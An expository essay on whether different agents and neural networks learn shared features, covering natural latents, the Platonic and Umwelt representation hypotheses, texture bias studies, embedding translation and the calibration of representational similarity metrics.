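In Wentworth and Lorell's setup, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to data in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a model that explains the data using a latent, a variable that need not appear in the data. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

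A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if it accounts for everything they have in common. Once someone knows its value, learning about one part gives no further help in predicting the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. Anyone who knows the exact bias learns nothing about the second batch by watching the first.

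A latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant if each part is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch reveals it. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. These conditions are much harder to meet than the requirements that troubled Thomasson, which any property satisfies.

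### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and $\Lambda'$ is redundant across them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. This is because both parts contain the information about $\Lambda'$, and $\Lambda$ accounts for all the information they share.

For two parts, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose someone knows that $\Lambda$ has the value $\lambda$, and let $p$ be the probability, given that knowledge, that $\Lambda'$ has some value $a$. Since each part alone reveals $\Lambda'$, whenever $f_1(X_1)$ equals $a$, so does $f_2(X_2)$. And since $\Lambda$ mediates, the probability that both equal $a$ is the product of the separate probabilities:

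$$p=P\big(f_1(X_1)=a\mid\lambda\big)\,P\big(f_2(X_2)=a\mid\lambda\big)=p^2.$$

The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1, so given $\Lambda$, each possible value of $\Lambda'$ is either certain or impossible.

This answers half of the question about translation. A natural latent of Alice's is redundant, so any latent of Bob's that mediates between the same parts must determine it. Alice does not need to know anything else about Bob's model to be sure of this. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label their values.

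Among latents that mediate, only natural ones come with the translation theorem's guarantee. Suppose Bob simply uses $X_1$ as his latent. This mediates, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ gives no further information about it. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it must then be a function of $X_1$ alone. Bob could equally well have used $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$ alone, which makes it redundant.

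### Temperature and coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If two regions of the gas are some distance apart and each holds a great many molecules, a careful measurement of either gives almost the same temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region barely help predict those in the other, because the chaotic motion of the gas has scrambled any finer connection. Temperature therefore also approximately mediates between the two regions.

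Wentworth and Lorell's theorem partly solves an older problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an artificial agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms do not appear, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. The theorem implies that if the new model makes the same predictions about the two regions of gas and accounts for what they have in common, its variables still determine the temperature, though someone would have to find out how.

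A coin example shows how the theorem works when a condition holds only approximately. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is approximately redundant, because both batches will nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair.

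Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. They calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, and the chance that the true bias lies within 0.03 of one half is 0.06. In those cases the uncertainty about the majority is about one bit, and otherwise it is close to zero, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

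In the approximate version of the theorem, the bound is the error in mediation, which is zero here, plus twice the error in redundancy. So someone who knows the bias should be uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits. Calculating that uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

But the majority result is not a natural latent. If Carol gets 900 heads in the first batch, she should expect about 900 in the second, and she couldn't predict that from knowing only that heads won. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the majority result carries less than one of them. Carol could instead record the bias to the nearest tenth. This would mediate better, because it accounts for more of what the batches share, but it would be less redundant, because it is harder to determine reliably from a single batch. Finer rounding would strengthen both effects.

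### What the two agents must already agree on

Quine's problem concerns models that make the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell's answer covers only such models. People with different standpoints may not even agree on predictions. In another of de Blanc's examples, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and then discovers that there are five. The two models predict different numbers of steps from end to end, so the theorem does not apply. De Blanc had a program search for the best approximate translation between them. The translation it found matched the ends correctly, but assigned the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half.

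Agreement is also a demanding condition for neural networks. Alice and Bob have complete probability models of the data, whereas an image classifier only assigns labels. Klabunde and colleagues found that image classifiers could become more similar internally while their predictions agreed less often. However, Alice and Bob need to agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$.

They also have to divide the data into the same parts, because different divisions can produce entirely different natural latents. Imagine a company with two shops, each of which files one report on Monday and one on Tuesday. Each report gives the name of the shop's manager, who is the same on both days, and the weather, which is the same at both shops. Suppose that the managers and the weather on each day are all independent of one another. If the reports are sorted by shop, the two piles share only the weather on both days,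 so the weather is the natural latent. If they are sorted by day instead, the piles share only the managers' names, and the managers are the natural latent.

So part of the standpoint problem comes back, because the data do not determine whether to sort by shop or by day. The better choice depends on what one wants to know. The size of the parts also matters. One roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is not redundant across a thousand single rolls, but it is approximately redundant across two batches of 500.

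The problem is smaller for networks than it was for ontologists. Nobody has to choose one way of sorting the reports, since a model can represent both the weather and the managers. Two networks may also divide up the data in the same way because of how they work. For example, language models that predict each word from the words before it all divide text into earlier and later parts. It is less clear which parts a language model and an image classifier would share.

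### When no natural latent exists

Alice and Bob agree about the weather in the two towns and about how to divide the data, but there is no exact natural latent for them to share. A natural latent must be redundant, meaning that its value can be worked out from either town's weather alone. Every combination of wet and dry sometimes occurs, so a variable that changed with the weather in one town would sometimes conflict with the reading from the other. The only exactly redundant variable is therefore a constant, which cannot explain why the towns usually have the same weather. So two agents can make perfect predictions and still have variables that do not translate.

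In other cases, only part of the data translates between models. A reader of Alfred and Jeremy's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) gives the example of two strings of random bits with identical first halves and unrelated second halves. The shared first half is an exact natural latent, so any model that accounts for what the strings have in common must determine it. But Bob's model can do that without including anything about the second halves, so Alice may not find them there.

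The concepts that translate between two agents may also be coarser than the ones either agent has in mind. A reader of an August 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, describes a room whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goosebumps. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the mirror from your skin. The mirror and your skin also give much the same information about the temperature, but neither shows it exactly. Both can show whether the temperature is above or below a certain point, if fog and goosebumps appear at about the same temperature.

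The post was meant to prove that a coarse variable of this kind always exists when the original variable meets looser conditions. Alfred and Jeremy found that one step of the proof was invalid, and a new, computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. It shows that the coarse variable's errors are at most a constant multiple of the original's. The constant was first 1,771 and later 96, so the guarantee is still weak, but the largest ratio Alfred and Jeremy found in their numerical searches was about 1.82.

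### Whether training finds the shared features

Being able to work out a feature from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. In the proof about translation, Bob could use the raw data as his latent. A photograph determines whether there is a cat in it, but it does not have a cat feature in the sense interpretability researchers mean. On Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature also has to play a causal part in what the network does. Even if two networks both use a natural latent, the theorem allows any function, however complicated, to connect their versions of it. The theorem is therefore consistent with weak universality but does not establish strong universality.

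Wentworth and Lorell have a reason to expect more. A natural latent contains the least information that can account for what the parts share, so a system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel would benefit from representing it. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof. Wentworth's wider conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many kinds of minds converge on roughly the same abstract concepts, including most human ones. The theorem supports this conjecture but is far from proving it.

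Proofs that training leads networks to the same representation need further assumptions. Simon and colleagues cite results showing convergence at the best possible solution for several training objectives, provided that a suitable process generated the data. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a result from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. For two matrices and any invertible matrix $T$,

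$$W_2W_1x=(W_2T)(T^{-1}W_1)x.$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, but their hidden layers can differ. For instance, $T^{-1}$ could stretch one direction of the hidden layer tenfold, and $T$ could shrink it back. Quine's problem therefore also arises in neural networks. Infinitely many solutions are equally good, and almost none of them have matching kernels.

Yet the usual training method picks out solutions that do match. It adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a random sample of the data, and this randomness acts like a slight penalty on solutions whose error is very sensitive to the weights. Ziyin and Chuang show that all the solutions with the smallest penalty have the same kernel, up to scale. This holds for networks of different widths and depths, and even if one network's inputs are a reversible linear transformation of the other's.

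All the competing solutions predict equally well, so the training method selects among them. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the world fixes the features than it first appears. Ziyin and Chuang note that none of Huh and colleagues' three pressures produces the perfect match. Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues thought might help networks converge, breaks it in this model. So does training in infinitely small steps without randomness, which leaves the hidden layers dependent on their starting weights.

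Ziyin and Chuang also find that, in this simple model, transforming a network's inputs leaves its learned representation unchanged, but transforming the outputs it has to produce can change the representation. So two networks can learn the same representation when they receive the same information in different forms, but may not when they have to give their answers in different forms.

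## The view that goals and circumstances fix the features networks learn

Bosch and colleagues supply the premise that different standpoints lead to different features, which the standpoint objection depends on. They borrow the term Umwelt from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee, for example, cannot see red but can see ultraviolet light, so it picks up signals from flowers that people cannot see.

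According to the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, a system's senses, surroundings, goals and resources determine which features it develops. Two systems share features where these constraints overlap and differ systematically where they do not. A neural network's constraints include its architecture, training data and objective, which together are the closest thing it has to a standpoint. The hypothesis is the strongest case for applying the objection to networks, but it changes the objection's prediction. Networks with different standpoints should still share some features, and networks with similar standpoints should share many.

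### Realism and pragmatism

Bosch and colleagues relate the dispute to an old one in philosophy. A realist holds that the world has a single structure, regardless of who observes it, and that a good representation matches that structure. They place the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in the realist tradition. A pragmatist judges a representation by its usefulness. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and what it can do to catch it, not simulate every particle. Different representations can then be equally good for different purposes, like a road map and a geological map of the same valley.

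Critics of upper ontologies, such as Sowa, respond to any proposed list of categories with the pragmatist's question, "for what purpose?" Bosch and colleagues similarly argue that a network trained to recognize dog breeds and one trained to find tumours detect different features, and that neither is a better model of the world.

Leaving things out can be an advantage. A brain that processed the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would have to be about ten times larger, and might be too slow to react to a blurred shape rushing towards it.

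A realist can accept all this about tigers and brains, because the world could have one structure while each animal represents only the part it needs. The disagreement that matters for neural networks is about what happens to the differences between them as they become more capable.

### Noise or adaptation

Both sides expect some shared features. Bosch and colleagues accept that a few may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation can all detect a solid obstacle.

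The two views explain mismatched features differently. Bosch and colleagues describe the Platonic position as an "Anna Karenina scenario" (after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families), in which successful networks resemble one another and each unsuccessful one has its own errors. If so, mismatches should shrink as networks gain data and capacity, and knowing how two networks' circumstances differ should not help predict their mismatches. If mismatches are adaptations, they should last, and the differences in circumstances should help predict them.

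Both views are easy to protect from contrary results. A believer in convergence can blame any mismatch on networks that are not yet good enough, and a believer in Umwelts can explain any match by an overlap that nobody had noticed. For example, light-sensitive cells evolved independently several times, which Bosch and colleagues attribute to constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level". That may be right, but the hypothesis is testable only if researchers specify the relevant constraints before comparing the systems.

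### Species and individuals

Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three for colour. Bogong moths have neurons that help them steer by the stars, and migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. Bosch and colleagues reasonably treat these traits as adaptations rather than failed attempts at one best model of the world.

But Huh and colleagues already accept that systems with different information cannot learn identical representations, so a bird's magnetic sense does not count against the weaker version of their hypothesis. Species that evolved in overlapping environments are a better test, and Bosch and colleagues report differences between those species too. Even so, an animal's brain has limited energy and a limited range of tasks, while the Platonic hypothesis is about systems with ample capacity and many tasks.

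People also differ from one another. In 2015, some people saw a dress in a photograph as blue and black, while others saw it as white and gold. Bosch and colleagues count this as a systematic difference, but the dress was actually blue and black, so a realist could say that the second group was mistaken. The researchers' examples of learning are more persuasive, since experience with reading, cars or Pokémon may give rise to new specialized regions in the brain. People with similar senses can therefore develop different features because their experiences differ.

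For artificial networks, Bosch and colleagues cite differences between networks that vary in depth or only in their random starting weights. The differences due to starting weights don't support their view, because two networks that differ only in those weights have the same Umwelt. The hypothesis allows for several equally good solutions, but a difference is not an adaptation if chance decides which solution a network reaches.

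### Do image networks still favour texture?

One of the best-known differences between people and image networks is that people rely on an object's shape, while networks are supposed to rely on its texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2018. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with elephant skin, and recorded which object people and networks reported. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

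$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) puts the score at about 0.96 for adults and typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for networks. A gap that large would support the Umwelt view if it persisted as networks improved.

The test has flaws, though. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture covers the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raises networks' scores, even though the shapes stay the same. The ratio also doesn't show how accurately a network recognizes shapes or textures.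 Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

Kim and colleagues built a new test from images that people could recognize more reliably. The widely used network ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, which is almost exactly balanced between texture and shape. Two families of larger image models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, relied more on shape.

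Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and using a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of its parts.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
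|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The network with basic training differs from people mainly in relying heavily on local shape. Modern training removes much of the difference, and CLIP's results are close to people's in every column. Someone who expects convergence could say the gap is closing as networks improve. Bosch and colleagues could reply that CLIP learned from captions people wrote, so its circumstances were more like ours. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) fits either reading, because standard image networks still relied mostly on texture in its conflict test, and guidance from language moved them towards shape.

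*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) argues that dependence on texture persists in models that handle both images and text. The researchers asked 26 of these models to name Pokémon from full-colour pictures and from silhouettes. GPT-4.1 fell from 79% to 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78% to 23%, though Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 27%. But a silhouette removes colour and internal edges as well as texture, and the researchers acknowledge that its low resolution may have caused some errors. Even dedicated fans recognize only about 70% of the first generation's silhouettes. The results show that many of these models struggle with outlines, but not that they prefer texture.

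So texture bias is no longer a safe example of a lasting difference. Experiments that change a network's circumstances support the Umwelt view better. Lu and colleagues, including Tim Kietzmann, who co-wrote the Umwelt paper, trained networks on images that began blurred, faint and low in colour and gradually became clearer, imitating the development of human sight from birth to age 25. One version of ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65%, compared with 0.34 and 63% after ordinary training. The two networks relied on different cues, although they had the same architecture and similar accuracy.

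Those scores come from the flawed test, but the effect also appeared when the researchers hid abstract shapes in scenes. A version trained to have a stronger bias towards shape identified 36% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on different kinds of images. It depended most on local shape for everyday photographs, relied more on colour for medical images, and was most sensitive to texture for aerial and satellite images. One would predict these differences from the networks' circumstances, since colour matters in diagnosing skin disease and fields have distinctive textures. However, each network had a narrow task, and Huh and colleagues do not expect narrow systems to converge. A network can also represent something without relying on it. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found shape information in the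 deeper layers of networks that did not consistently use it to classify images.

### Giving different networks the same constraint

If constraints determine features, adding the same strong constraint to different networks should make them more alike. Adversarial training provides one. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, an algorithm searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly:

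$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. A larger $\epsilon$ means a stricter constraint.

*If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) reports that image networks with different architectures became more similar as they became more robust to such changes. The researchers first had to deal with the correlated features that Olah and colleagues had warned about. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another by their tails.

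To separate them, the researchers gradually alter a picture of something else, such as a toucan, until it produces the same activations in one network as a picture of a cat. The tail network yields a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear network does not respond to it. Nine ordinary networks had an average similarity of 0.67 out of 1 on normal photographs, but much less on these "inverted" images. Robust training raised the similarity on inverted images. Jones proposed a modified universality hypothesis, that different architectures converge on similar features under sufficient constraints. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found a similar effect in four architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures.

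These results fit both Bosch and colleagues' view and the Platonic argument that a harder task leaves fewer acceptable representations. Accuracy helps to separate the two explanations. In the October 2025 re-examination by Klabunde and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% without robust training to 62.8% at the strictest level. The networks became more alike while getting worse at the original task, so greater capability at that task cannot explain the convergence. A defender of the Platonic view could answer that they were getting better at a different task, classifying images altered to fool them. When the alterations were small, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26% of images correctly, while one trained against alterations of that size classified 67% correctly.

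Klabunde and colleagues used four similarity metrics to compare up to seven architectures on each of three image collections. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness in all three collections, but on normal images it did so only on ImageNet1k. So for normal images, the data affected the outcome even when the added constraint was the same.

They also investigated why robust networks with similar representations disagreed more often about what a picture showed. Differences in representation did not seem to be the cause, since three of the four metrics gave higher similarity for the pictures on which networks disagreed. The researchers then replaced each network's final classification layer and trained only the new one. Most pairs agreed more often than before, even though their accuracy was lower, which usually reduces agreement.

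Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original final layers had too little time to adjust because the layers beneath them settled late in training. If so, this disagreement was closer to unfinished learning than to adaptation, which favours the Anna Karenina scenario. The claim that training one robust network is as good as training them all is still too strong, since Klabunde and colleagues conclude that only some parts of networks are universal.

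### When general models face the same constraints

Both views may predict that large general models will learn similar features. As developers train these models on more of the available data and for more tasks, the models' circumstances become more alike, so their features should converge even if circumstances fix them. Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that networks may resemble brains because both face similar tasks and data.

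Bosch and colleagues think existing networks share a "human-centric Umwelt". Image models learn from photographs that people took, often using categories that people named, and language models share much of their training text with one another. The similarities found so far might therefore come from studying only networks trained in a small range of the possible circumstances.

They also argue that giving a bee more brain capacity and data would not give it human representations, because its other constraints would remain. A huge model might combine every Umwelt, but they predict that it would need some way to select the information relevant to each situation. Only parts of the model would then resemble any particular animal's representations.

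That is a good answer for a neuroscientist who wants a model of a bee, but it does not show that two such huge models would differ. If both combined every Umwelt, they should share a great many features.

To distinguish the views, researchers would have to increase the networks' capability while keeping their goals different. They could train two series of ever larger networks on the same photographs, one to answer any question a botanist might ask and the other any question a pilot might ask. The Platonic view predicts that the gap between the two series' features would keep shrinking as the networks grew, while the Umwelt view predicts that it would level off.

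## Whether two networks can be compared without a neutral standard

Testing whether a botanist's network and a pilot's network become more alike as they grow requires a way to measure the gap between them. The objection about neutral standpoints seems to apply to that measurement too. If nobody has a neutral way to choose categories, there may be no neutral way to judge whether two sets of categories match.

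Ontologists had this difficulty with the two accounting standards. Smith thought they could link the standards only through the people and transactions that both describe. Researchers who compare networks are better placed, because they can give both networks the same inputs.

### Fitting a map between two networks

Suppose researchers show 1,000 photographs to two networks and record one layer's activations in each. They put the results in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per photograph. If the tables are the same width, they can look for the rotation (or reflection) $Q$ that brings the second as close as possible to the first:

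$$Q^*=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2.$$

The quantity on the right is the sum of squared differences between matching entries. Finding the rotation that minimizes this sum is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Rotations preserve distances, so the fit can be good only if both networks arrange the photographs in nearly the same shape. Researchers can also allow any linear map, including ones that stretch or shear the space.

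Nobody has to name a category. The photographs provide the common reference that the transactions were supposed to provide for accountants. Researchers can test the map by using it to connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other, which they call stitching. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) reports this test on pairs of networks of identical design. The stitched networks classified 96.8% of handwritten digits correctly. On small photographs they scored 73.5% with ten categories and 34.5% with a hundred, where guessing would give 1%.

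### Translation without shared inputs

A map between two networks is much easier to find when both have processed the same inputs, because the paired inputs work like a bilingual dictionary. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found maps without paired inputs for text encoders, networks that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two encoders can give the same sentence completely unrelated lists.

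Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator on about a million embeddings from each encoder, all from different texts. Because there are no paired embeddings of the same text to learn from, the translator is trained to meet three other requirements. Translated embeddings must be hard to distinguish from real ones, as judged by another network trained to tell them apart. An embedding translated to the other space and back must end up near where it started. Embeddings that were similar before translation must remain similar afterwards. For one pair of encoders, dropping either the round trip or the preservation of similarities reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

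Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new texts and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates came from the same text. It did for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the encoders. Some pairs were easy because both encoders were derived from the same earlier network, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, but accuracy was at least 82% for the other pairs too.

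The method also clearly failed in some cases. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for encoders with different origins, and from 0% to 72% when one of the encoders was CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. It also needed plenty of data, with accuracy rising from 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the encoders to 81% with 50,000.

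*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a much simpler method than vec2vec. It sorts each encoder's embeddings into about twenty clusters and measures how similar the clusters are. If one encoder has a cluster that is close to a second and far from a third, the method looks for three clusters with the same relations in the other encoder. The matched clusters give a rough map, which the method improves by repeatedly matching translated embeddings to their nearest neighbours. It picks the right text 96% to 100% of the time and takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor.

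Dar's map is close to a pure rotation, so the encoders arrange texts in similar shapes as well as containing the same information. This supports strong universality for this kind of network. The shapes are not identical, though, and picking the right text out of 8,192 doesn't require them to be. After translation, the average cosine similarity to the correct embedding was between 0.49 and 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. These figures somewhat understate the match because the method first subtracts the average embedding.

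Narayanaswamy and colleagues also tried to find their rotations without pairs, by turning one set of points until its dense regions lay over those of the other. The stitched networks did almost as well as before, with 96.6% on digits and 72.8% and 31.2% on the photographs. But the method often still needed some pairs for CLIP and for matching English words to French ones. The researchers suspect that the method works better when the points have less symmetry. An irregular shape fits onto itself in only one rotation, but the corners of a square fit in four, and you can't tell from the shape which is right.

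These results show that two networks can be translated into each other without a third, neutral scheme. They are a weaker test of whether differing standpoints matter, because the networks' standpoints were similar. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and kind of input. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) add in *Back into Plato's Cave* that attempts to match images with text this way have relied on small, restricted collections and do not scale to realistic data.

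### What each metric leaves out

Anyone who fits a map between two networks has to decide which maps to allow. A stretched copy of a network counts as different if only rotations are allowed, but as the same if any linear map is allowed. Similarity metrics involve the same kind of decision, so the comparison still depends on a choice of standpoint.

Imagine a network A with two neurons, one for how bright a picture is and one for how large the object in it is. Network B has the same activation space rotated by 45 degrees. Here are their activations for four pictures, each average in one respect and extreme in the other:

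| Picture | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Large | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dark | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Small | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

B's first neuron responds to pictures that are bright or small, and its second to pictures that are bright or large, so neither tracks brightness alone. Every neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every neuron in B. Each therefore accounts for half of the variation in the other, and neither way of pairing the neurons is better than the other. Yet the distance between any two pictures is the same in both networks.

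Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is one of the most common similarity metrics. It asks whether pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Once each column of $X$ and $Y$ has an average of zero, the score is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A and B, the numerator is 8 and each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt 8$, so the score is a perfect 1. A metric that paired up neurons and averaged the strengths of their correlations would give 0.71.

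Both scores are correct, and which one matters depends on the question. If features are directions, B has a brightness direction halfway between its two neurons, and the perfect score is appropriate. Someone who wants to read the network one neuron at a time needs the other score. Neither score shows that B uses brightness as a feature. B might use "bright and small" and "bright and large" instead, and its CKA with A would still be 1.

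Suppose a third network is like A except that its size neuron responds three times as strongly. Its CKA with A is 0.78, because size now has much more influence on which pictures count as similar. Canonical correlation analysis still gives 1, because reversible linear changes don't affect it.

Mutual nearest neighbours, the metric that Huh and colleagues relied on most, leaves out even more. For each input $i$, researchers list the $k$ inputs whose activations are closest to it in each network. The score is the average share of the lists that overlap:

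$$\text{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

The score depends only on which inputs are in the lists. Squaring every distance in one network would not change the score, because the closest inputs would still be the closest.

### How much similarity is chance?

Unrelated networks can also get high scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić give two reasons why this is a particular problem for claims about larger networks.

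One is width, the number of neurons in a layer. With many dimensions and a limited number of inputs, some patterns in two unrelated sets of activations will agree by accident. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average linear CKA when the inputs are paired at random:

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two layers use. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each use 100 dimensions would score about 0.10 by chance, and two that each use 500 would score about 0.49.

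The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144, even if all the scores are noise. Larger networks are usually wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge when they have not.

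Gröger and colleagues correct for this with a permutation test. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and calculate the score again. After hundreds of shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

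For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score remains 1. If the raw score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the threshold is also based on the highest score after each shuffle, so it accounts for the extra chances of a high score in deeper networks.

Mutual nearest neighbours needs little correction for chance. In a shuffled comparison, any other input has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being on the second network's list, so the expected overlap is also $k/(n-1)$, however wide the networks are. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, that is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported 0.16, which is far higher.

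Gröger and colleagues repeated that comparison on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and lowered the correlation for a score based on the Procrustes fit from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on a shared overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things.

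Shi and colleagues accept that raw CKA scores are inflated but argue that the correction can hide real convergence. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.30 for a small model and 0.35 for a large one, but the large model has another layer that raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20. The calibrated scores are then 0.22 and 0.19, so the large model appears less similar.

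Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four families. They studied only three sizes of LLaMA-1, too few to establish a trend, so global convergence is again an open question.

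### Coarse and fine agreement

Shared neighbours are also weaker evidence that two networks are similar when the collection of inputs is small. If a collection contains only two photographs of cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour for almost any competent network. Koepke and colleagues note that in a larger collection, a vision model might match cars in the same pose, while a language model matches captions about the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million inputs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score remained stable when they also lengthened the lists of neighbours to keep each at 1% of the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

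Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of this fall occurs because the test is stricter in a larger collection, since an input's ten nearest neighbors among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024. They measured how quickly agreement declines for different pairs of models as the collection grows. Chance agreement would halve with each doubling of the collection, but the score fell by about a third for a vision model and a language model, by about 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two copies of a language model trained from different seeds.

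Two networks with the same architecture, data and task agree even about fine details, while two that receive different kinds of input agree mainly about broad groupings. This is some of the most direct evidence on standpoints, and it is the pattern we would expect if circumstances fix the features. Huh and colleagues could accept it too, since they predict that agreement will grow with capability, not that it is already complete.

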